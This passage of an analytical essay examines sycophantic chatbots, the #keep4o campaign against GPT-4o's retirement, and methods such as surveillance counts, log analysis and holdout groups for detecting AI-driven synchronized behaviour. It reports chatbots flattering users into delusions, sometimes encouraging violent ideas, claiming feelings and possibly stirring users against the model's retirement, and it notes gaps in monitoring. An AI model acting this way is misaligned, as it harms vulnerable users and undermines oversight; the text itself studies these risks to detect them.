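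Users and chatbots seemed to encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too, and such conversations lasted more than twice as long as others. This is only a correlation, since someone falling in love with a chatbot will probably keep talking to it anyway.

The delusions had common themes. Nine of the 19 logs contained invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. People's actions varied much more. One person decided to notify space agencies of a discovery, another tried to found a church, and a third planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A shared tendency in a model can therefore lead people towards similar beliefs without leading them to take the same action or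 to act at the same time.

The study can't show how common such delusions are or whether GPT-4o caused them, because Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. GPT-4o's large share of the messages is also weak evidence against that model in particular. It accounts for 81 percent of them, not far above its 65 percent share of all queries in Lopez's estimate, and one user accounts for 31 percent of the messages in the study.

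Other models behave in similar ways. Moore and colleagues also found flattery and delusional content in the conversations with GPT-5. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who had reported such delusions, and found that they still showed the same kinds of behaviour. Retiring one model therefore doesn't remove the common cause if its replacement has similar tendencies. These tendencies are also harder to notice than Grok's claims about South Africa, because they usually fit the conversation.

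### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users asked for the old model back during Altman's Reddit question-and-answer session. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

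*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some people mourned a friend they had named.

Others were angry that OpenAI had not let them choose. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the rest. The share was 52 percent in the posts that used the strongest language, such as "forced", but there were only 31. Lai concludes that removing users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The data are consistent with this, although writing about being forced to switch is already close to writing about rights.

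Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting reached a first peak when OpenAI removed the model in August, rose again after the announcement in late January, and was highest around the retirement in February. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 6,262, or 11 percent, were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. OpenAI's response to its users (8,787) and people's experiences with the model (8,548) were each the main theme of more posts. These counts are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, classified the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it identified the themes.

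Fewer people took part in the more demanding actions:

| Action | Participation |
| --- | --- |
| Posting on X with #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts |
| Petition to keep GPT-4o available, begun in April 2025 | 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026 |
| Petition to release the model for non-commercial research, begun in February 2026 | 472 signatures |
| Vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, 28 February 2026 | just over 30 people |

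Campaigners also posted proof that they had cancelled their subscriptions and filled the comments on Altman's livestreams. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users building their own versions of the model. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model so that anyone could run it, or at least to promise not to delete it.

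量子位 reports that the restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 was the campaign's only victory, and that OpenAI has never responded to the requests to publish the model. The campaign may also have influenced later models, since OpenAI says the feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI then cited this improvement as a reason to retire GPT-4o.

The 6,270 accounts are equivalent to about 0.005 percent of the roughly 120 million people who may have used GPT-4o daily in mid-2025. Facebook's voting message moved a share almost eighty times as large. But by January 2026, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. That was 190,000 people if ChatGPT still had 190 million daily users, and the main petition gained about one signature for every eight of them. This comparison is rough because people could sign without using the model. Campaigners also called the 0.1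 percent figure misleading, since free users could not select GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5.

### Whether the model mobilized its users

Lopez writes that GPT-4o "inspired" the August 2025 campaign and doubts that the campaign succeeded just by luck, but provides no logs containing a request from the model to campaign. "Inspired" could mean that GPT-4o generated messages telling people to protest, or that people became so attached to it that they protested on their own initiative.

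Direct encouragement from GPT-4o is unlikely to have been the main cause of the first protest. Users had no warning that OpenAI would remove the model in August, so they could not have discussed the removal with it beforehand. Once the protest began, most of them could not use the model until OpenAI restored it. At most, earlier conversations might have prepared them to protest. Lopez reports that some spiral personas were already arguing for AI rights in June.

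GPT-4o had more opportunity to encourage the second protest. After the announcement of 29 January, paying users could talk to GPT-4o about its retirement for another 15 days, and posting on X peaked around the end of that period. Some users may have asked the model what they should do.

An ordinary consumer protest would explain most of what Wu and Lai found. The peaks follow OpenAI's public decisions, many of the complaints are about choice or fair treatment, and the hashtag let people see that others felt as they did. People also organize against changes to products that can't talk to them, and Lai compares Keep4o with #DeleteFacebook and #SaveTikTok. In November 2026, after OpenAI announced that it would retire an older voice feature on 11 December, ChatGPT users started a petition called *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*. It makes much the same case, that people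 rely on the feature and should have a choice. The comparison is imperfect because some of these users may also be attached to a particular voice.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was unusually good at bonding with people. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models the same 14 emotional conversations and scored 2,100 replies. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy, although many campaigners had said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Users may have been missing a familiar tone or a shared history. But the study's automated scoring system may miss what people loved about GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 version tested was the smallest.

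But a chatbot, unlike an ordinary product, can tell its users that it has feelings. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, users repeatedly worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and one came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide. People who believe a company is about to kill a friend have a stronger motive to protest than people who are losing a useful tool. GPT-4o could have given users that motive without mentioning a petition.

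The most likely explanation is that many people became attached to GPT-4o through separate conversations, and OpenAI's announcements then gave them a reason to act at the same time. They found each other on X and learned what others were doing. The model probably influenced who cared enough to protest, but there is little evidence that it determined when or how they protested.

### What evidence could settle the question

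The most direct evidence would be campaigners' dated chat logs, especially those from the 15 days before GPT-4o's retirement. They would show who first mentioned a protest and whether the user had already posted or read about one. If the user raised the idea and asked for help with a post, GPT-4o was just a writing tool. If GPT-4o often suggested campaigning to people who had not mentioned it, the claim that it mobilized them would be much stronger.

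A model agreeing with a user's idea would be weaker evidence than the model suggesting it, because a flattering model supports most of what its users propose. In the delusion logs, the chatbot sometimes encouraged even violent ideas, in 17 percent of cases according to one passage of the paper and 33 percent according to another. Researchers would therefore have to compare users who were undecided with similar people who had talked to a different model.

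An experiment could give several models the same script, in which a user mentions that the model will soon be retired, and count how often each one suggests taking action. Outside researchers can no longer do this properly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers would keep access, but Wu reports that the updated version from ChatGPT disappeared from the developer service on 17 February 2026. The newest dated version left there was from November 2024, before the burst of spiral personas. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version.

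OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on 13 February. If losing a choice of model was enough to make people protest, people who used those models just as heavily should have protested at similar rates. A much higher rate among GPT-4o's users would suggest that something about that model prompted the protests, but it would not show whether users were following its suggestions or were fond of it.

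OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT was switching emotional conversations to other models, which allows a sharper test. If GPT-4o was encouraging people to campaign during those conversations, users who were switched more often should have campaigned less. If users were protesting because OpenAI had overridden their choice of model, those switched more often should have campaigned more. The test would need to compare people whose conversations were equally emotional, since people who have more emotional conversations may be more attached to the model regardless of switching. Only OpenAI has the records to make this comparison.

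## What monitoring could detect

OpenAI's records could show whether GPT-4o urged its users to campaign, but they cover only part of what those users then did. Evidence about synchronized behaviour is usually split between organizations in this way. Hospitals, banks and petition sites have records of what people did and when, AI companies have records of what their chatbots told people, and social media platforms have records of which accounts post together. Even with all these records, it would be hard to tell whether the conversations caused the actions, unless a company had withheld a change to its chatbot from some users and could compare them with the rest.

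### Counting what people do

Health agencies have long watched whole populations for sudden changes. They count the symptoms people report to helplines and emergency departments, without waiting for laboratory results, and software raises an alarm when a count is unusually high.

*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, a study of New York City's system, describes a common rule. The software calculates the average and standard deviation of the counts from seven earlier days, and raises an alert if the latest count is at least three standard deviations above the average. If hospitals average 40 patients a day with some symptom and the standard deviation is 6, the software raises an alert at 58 patients.

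If daily counts followed a bell curve with a known average, chance alone would raise such an alert about once in 740 days. Real rules give false alarms far more often. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, tested several on simulated data modelled on English health records. A version of the seven-day rule gave false alarms on about 17 percent of days without an outbreak, probably in part because a week is too short to show how much a count normally varies. Public Health England, then the national agency, used a method for daily data that allows for weekdays, months and public holidays, and this method gave false alarms on 4.7 percent of days.

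The agency was checking more than 12,000 series of counts every day, so even a 4.7 percent false alarm rate would mean over 500 false alarms a day. Staff therefore reviewed the alarms and acted on only some of them. In the simulations, all the methods were very likely to catch large outbreaks but were much less reliable for the smallest ones. *Anomaly Detection*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a weekly rule that raises an alarm when a count passes the upper 95 percent bound of a forecast. Even with a perfect forecast, this rule would produce two or three false alarms a year for each series.

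The outbreak of tic-like symptoms shows how such a system performs when something new appears. Radhakrishnan, Leeb and colleagues (2022) found in *Pediatric Emergency Department Visits Associated with Mental Health Conditions* that the share of emergency visits by American girls aged 12 to 17 that involved tic disorders was 3.65 times its 2019 level in 2020 and 3.94 times that level in 2021. Part of the increase reflects a fall in other visits, but the number of tic visits also rose.

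Radhakrishnan and colleagues published these figures in February 2022, long after specialist clinics had noticed the new patients. CDC's *Pandemic's Impact on Children and Teens Studied* describes the records as arriving in near real time, so slow data can't explain the delay. More likely, nobody had thought to look at tics among teenage girls. The counts also could not show a cause, and the researchers mention pandemic stress and videos of severe tics as possibilities.

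Other outcomes are easier to count. A bank knows about a withdrawal at once, and a petition site can record the second each person signs. When depositors took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in a day, the surge was obvious without statistical analysis. But a legislator's office that gets thousands of extra calls still doesn't know whether the callers had heard from a chatbot, a trade union or the evening news. It could ask them, though they may not remember or want to say.

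Counting also works only if people do the same thing. The deluded chatbot users whom Moore and colleagues studied acted so differently that a thousand people like them could react to the same model without raising the count of any one action enough to trigger an alarm.

### Searching patient records

Hospitals can also search doctors' notes for mentions of chatbots. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee did this for *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and three raters then read the notes of patients with psychosis. They judged that 28 patients had "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. A keyword search alone would have mixed these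 patients with 17 who had used AI without apparent harm and 28 who had delusions about AI but no sign in their notes of having used it.

The 28 patients were 0.013 percent of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Sixty-one percent of them were having their first episode of psychosis. The chatbot had usually worsened existing symptoms and rarely set off new ones. The study covers a single centre, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

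Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed, because chatbot use also grew enormously over those years and doctors became more likely to ask patients about it.

A Danish study searched for a wider range of harm. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the researchers scanned more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions or suicidal thoughts. Mentions of harmful use increased over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, said in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that greater awareness among staff probably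 caused part of the increase. He also thought that many more cases had gone undetected.

Doctors can record only what patients tell them, so these studies probably undercount cases. They also include far too few cases to trigger an alarm. Vanderbilt saw about one case a month after May 2024, whereas the English daily method raises an alarm only when a count exceeds three. A hundred centres of the same size would together see about 100 cases a month. If cases were independent, a 30 percent rise would be three standard deviations, so pooling records could make such a rise detectable.

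Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether patients' symptoms worsened before or after they began using the chatbot more, though something else might have caused both.

### What AI companies can read

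AI companies can look for signs of crisis among their users before anyone reaches a hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of its users showed such signs in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users given in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

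| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, if there were 800 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, and many of these people may not be in crisis. OpenAI compares detection to testing for a rare disease. If 100 people in a million are ill and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 healthy people along with the 100 who are ill. Clinicians who rated the model's replies to such users agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

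False positives matter less for detecting a change. If the system makes the same mistakes every week and flags 560,000 people, chance would typically move that number by only about 750, assuming the cases are independent. A rise of 2 percent, or 11,200 people, would stand out, though no hospital could detect it. But OpenAI published only one estimate for each sign, so outsiders can't see whether the numbers jumped after an update such as the one in April 2025 that made the model more flattering. The company also warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change.

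Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for something closer to influence over behaviour. They used a tool called Clio to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical requests. A stronger model rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values, and then summarized each conversation. Software grouped similar summaries, and the researchers read only descriptions of the groups, not the conversations themselves.

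The model rated 0.076 percent of conversations, about one in 1,300, as carrying a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The most common cause was flattery that confirmed what the user already thought, and fabrication was rare. Severe risks to moral judgement and to action were rarer than those to beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

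Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had materialized. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or cancelling a subscription. In 0.018 percent, or about 270 conversations, the user had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Many of these users had sent a message Claude had drafted. The true figures are probably higher, because researchers can't tell from the log that someone sent a message unless the person mentions it later.

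Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risk a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings would have counted them as successes. Such risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in conversations that users submitted as feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

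The same method could be adapted to look for synchronized behaviour, though the study did not try this. The retired teacher and the electrician would get different arguments for phoning the senator, but summaries of both conversations would include Claude's suggestion to call on Tuesday. A company that grouped conversations by what the AI asked people to do could notice thousands of such suggestions within hours, perhaps before anyone had called.

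The company would not learn how many people called, and it could not see conversations with a rival's chatbot or with an open model running on someone else's computer. If the company itself had given the instruction, it would have little reason to look.

### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms and outside researchers look for coordination by comparing accounts, because a single account in a covert network can look ordinary. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2021) describes the general method. An analyst picks a kind of trace that accounts leave, such as the links they share, the images they post or when they post. The analyst then measures how similar each pair of accounts is, giving more weight to rare traces than to common ones, keeps only the strongest connections, and examines the clusters that remain.

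Matching post times are stronger evidence of coordination when they recur. Suppose 1,000 unconnected accounts each post once a day, at a random minute, for ten days. The chance that two particular accounts post in the same minute on at least five of those days is about 4 in 100 trillion. There are roughly 500,000 pairs of accounts, so the chance that at least one pair does this is about one in 50 million. Real people's post times coincide more often, because many people post at lunchtime or react to the same news. Even so, a group that keeps posting in the same minute probably has one controller.

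AI swarms weaken some of these clues, because a search for copied text finds little when a model words each post differently. Analysts can compare the meaning of posts instead, but people who sincerely hold the same opinion will also look similar.

Private persuasion is harder to detect because there may be no false accounts to find. The teacher and the electrician are real people with years of ordinary activity. They did not post the AI's messages, and no one outside the company can read their chats. They also have only one action in common, so they don't produce the repeated coincidences that expose a network of false accounts.

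People who receive different personalized messages may still act at the same time, on the same target, with the same request. If thousands of people who had never contacted a senator all call at noon on Tuesday about the same bill, the senator's office can see the pattern even if their reasons differ. An operator could hide the timing by suggesting a different day to each person, but can't easily do so if the plan requires everyone to act on one day. However, the pattern would look much the same if a trade union had asked its members to call.

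The platforms have most of the data for this work, including internet addresses, devices and sign-up details that outside researchers seldom see. Legislators' offices and petition sites have records of the actions themselves, but may have little reason to compare those records with anyone else's.

### Holding some users back

A holdout group is a random set of users from whom a company withholds a change so that it can measure the change's effect on everyone else. Of these methods, only holdout groups show cause directly.

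Suppose a region has 1,000 emergency visits for panic attacks in a normal week, 300 of them by users of one AI assistant. An update to the assistant then makes panic attacks more likely among its users. How large must the increase be before anyone can detect it?

A health agency that counts all visits would compare the weekly total with the usual 1,000. If visits are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at about 95 extra visits. Users normally make 300 of the 1,000 visits and would have to make all the extra ones, so their visits must rise by 95/300, or about 32 percent, to trigger the alarm.

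Weekly totals also rise and fall for reasons that affect everyone, such as exams or bad weather. If these swings have a standard deviation of 5 percent, or 50 visits, the two sources of variation combine as

√(1,000 + 50²) ≈ 59

The alarm then needs 177 extra visits, a rise of about 59 percent among users.

Now suppose the company gives the update to a random half of its users. Each half would normally make 150 visits. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of √(150 + 150), or about 17, so three standard deviations is a gap of 52 visits, or a rise of about 35 percent in the half with the update. Exams and bad weather affect both halves alike and largely cancel out, so the rise needed to reach three standard deviations stays at about 35 percent however large those shared swings are.

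An increase of exactly this size would reach the threshold only about half the time, because random variation can also lower the count. The last column shows the increase needed for an 80% chance of detection.

| Comparison | Rise among affected users that equals three standard deviations | Rise needed for an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional total, independent visits | 32% | 41% |
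| Regional total, with 5% weekly swings | 59% | 79% |
| Two equal groups of users | 35% | 45% |

The split's advantage grows with the number of people. Across 100 such regions with the same weekly swings, the agency's alarm would still detect only a rise of about 50 percent or more among users, because shared swings don't average out. Comparing the two groups of users could detect a rise of 3.5 percent. A company planning a single comparison could also use a lower threshold than an agency that watches thousands of counts. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two standard deviations, the split could detect a rise of 23 percent in one region.

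Companies may not want to keep half their users on an old version. If a company kept only 5 percent on it, it would expect just 15 visits a week from that group in one region, and visits by the other users would have to rise by nearly 80 percent for the company to detect the change. With data combined from 100 regions, it could detect a rise of 8 percent.

The company also needs to know which group the patients belonged to, and hospitals don't share their records with chatbot makers. Matching users to hospital records in groups, as Facebook's researchers did with voting records, would avoid this problem. A company could also release an update to different regions in different weeks, in random order. Health agencies could then compare regions using the counts they already have, without identifying anybody. This comparison would be somewhat less precise, because a local flu outbreak or heatwave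 would not affect all regions equally.

Staggering an update's release by region deals better with contagion. If people with the update influence friends without it, both groups change, and the difference between them understates the update's effect. When everyone in a region gets the update together, most of that influence stays within the region and is measured as part of the effect. Spreading the release over several weeks also reduces the danger if the update unintentionally pushes many people in the same direction, because fewer people encounter it at the same time.

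Companies already run experiments of this kind, but they often measure whether users like a change rather than how it affects what they do. OpenAI's trials of its flattering update showed that users liked it. The company could also have kept a holdout group on the old version and compared what the two groups did over several months. Even a good holdout experiment is too slow to stop a request that most users receive in the morning and act on by noon, but it would help explain the event afterwards by showing whether the holdout group had acted less.

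### What the rules require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring such monitoring. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation covers using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter that contains these commitments, and Meta refused to sign.

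Companies that follow the code keep gathering evidence after a model's release. The code suggests methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Companies also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within 15 days if someone's physical or mental health has been seriously harmed. But this duty begins only when a company knows or suspects that its model was involved. The code does not require holdout groups or any count of what users go on to do, so a company could follow it and never find out that its model was involved.

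Since October 2025, detailed rules under the EU's Digital Services Act have let outside researchers approved by a national regulator request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Researchers therefore can't use these rules to request a chatbot's logs unless the Commission designates the service, and even then privacy law would restrict access to private conversations. Platforms don't always cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

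AI companies also disagree about how to classify persuasion in their own safety policies. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated how persuasive each model was, and GPT-4o scored "medium". In April 2025, ten days before the flattering update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. It said it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

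In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale.

Testing whether a model is unusually good at manipulation is reasonable, but it could miss a model that has only a slight effect on each person in a population close to a tipping point. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal this danger, because it depends on how many people use the model and when.

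### Privacy and lawful protest

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and some will stop if they think someone is watching. Grouped summaries like Anthropic's reduce this risk, although an AI still has to process every conversation and users must trust the company's account of what its staff can see. Linking conversations to hospital or bank records is a greater intrusion. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids most of this intrusion, because researchers need only the totals for each group.

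A more serious danger is that governments could use the same tools against their own citizens. Petitions, strikes and marches are deliberately synchronized. A system that looked for shared timing and requests would very probably have flagged the posts announcing Nepal's march of 8 September 2025, and the government could have used the alert to arrest the organizers.

Monitoring would produce many false alarms, because covert campaigns are probably much rarer than genuine ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 surges of petitions, calls and protests in a year, and hidden AI persuasion is behind 10 of them. A detector that catches nine of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag about 59 surges, of which about 50 would be ordinary politics. An alert could justify asking an AI company what its system had been telling people, but it would be a poor reason to investigate the people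 who took part.

Monitoring the AI is less risky than monitoring its users. Regulators or researchers could pose as a thousand different people, talk to a chatbot every day and record the actions it encourages. If it urged most of them to phone the same senator on Tuesday, they would have found a common cause for any surge in calls without reading anyone's private messages. Such tests would miss requests that the AI makes only to people who have used it for months, or only to those with a particular history. The testers would have to maintain some of their invented users for a long time, and the company must not be able to tell which accounts are fake.
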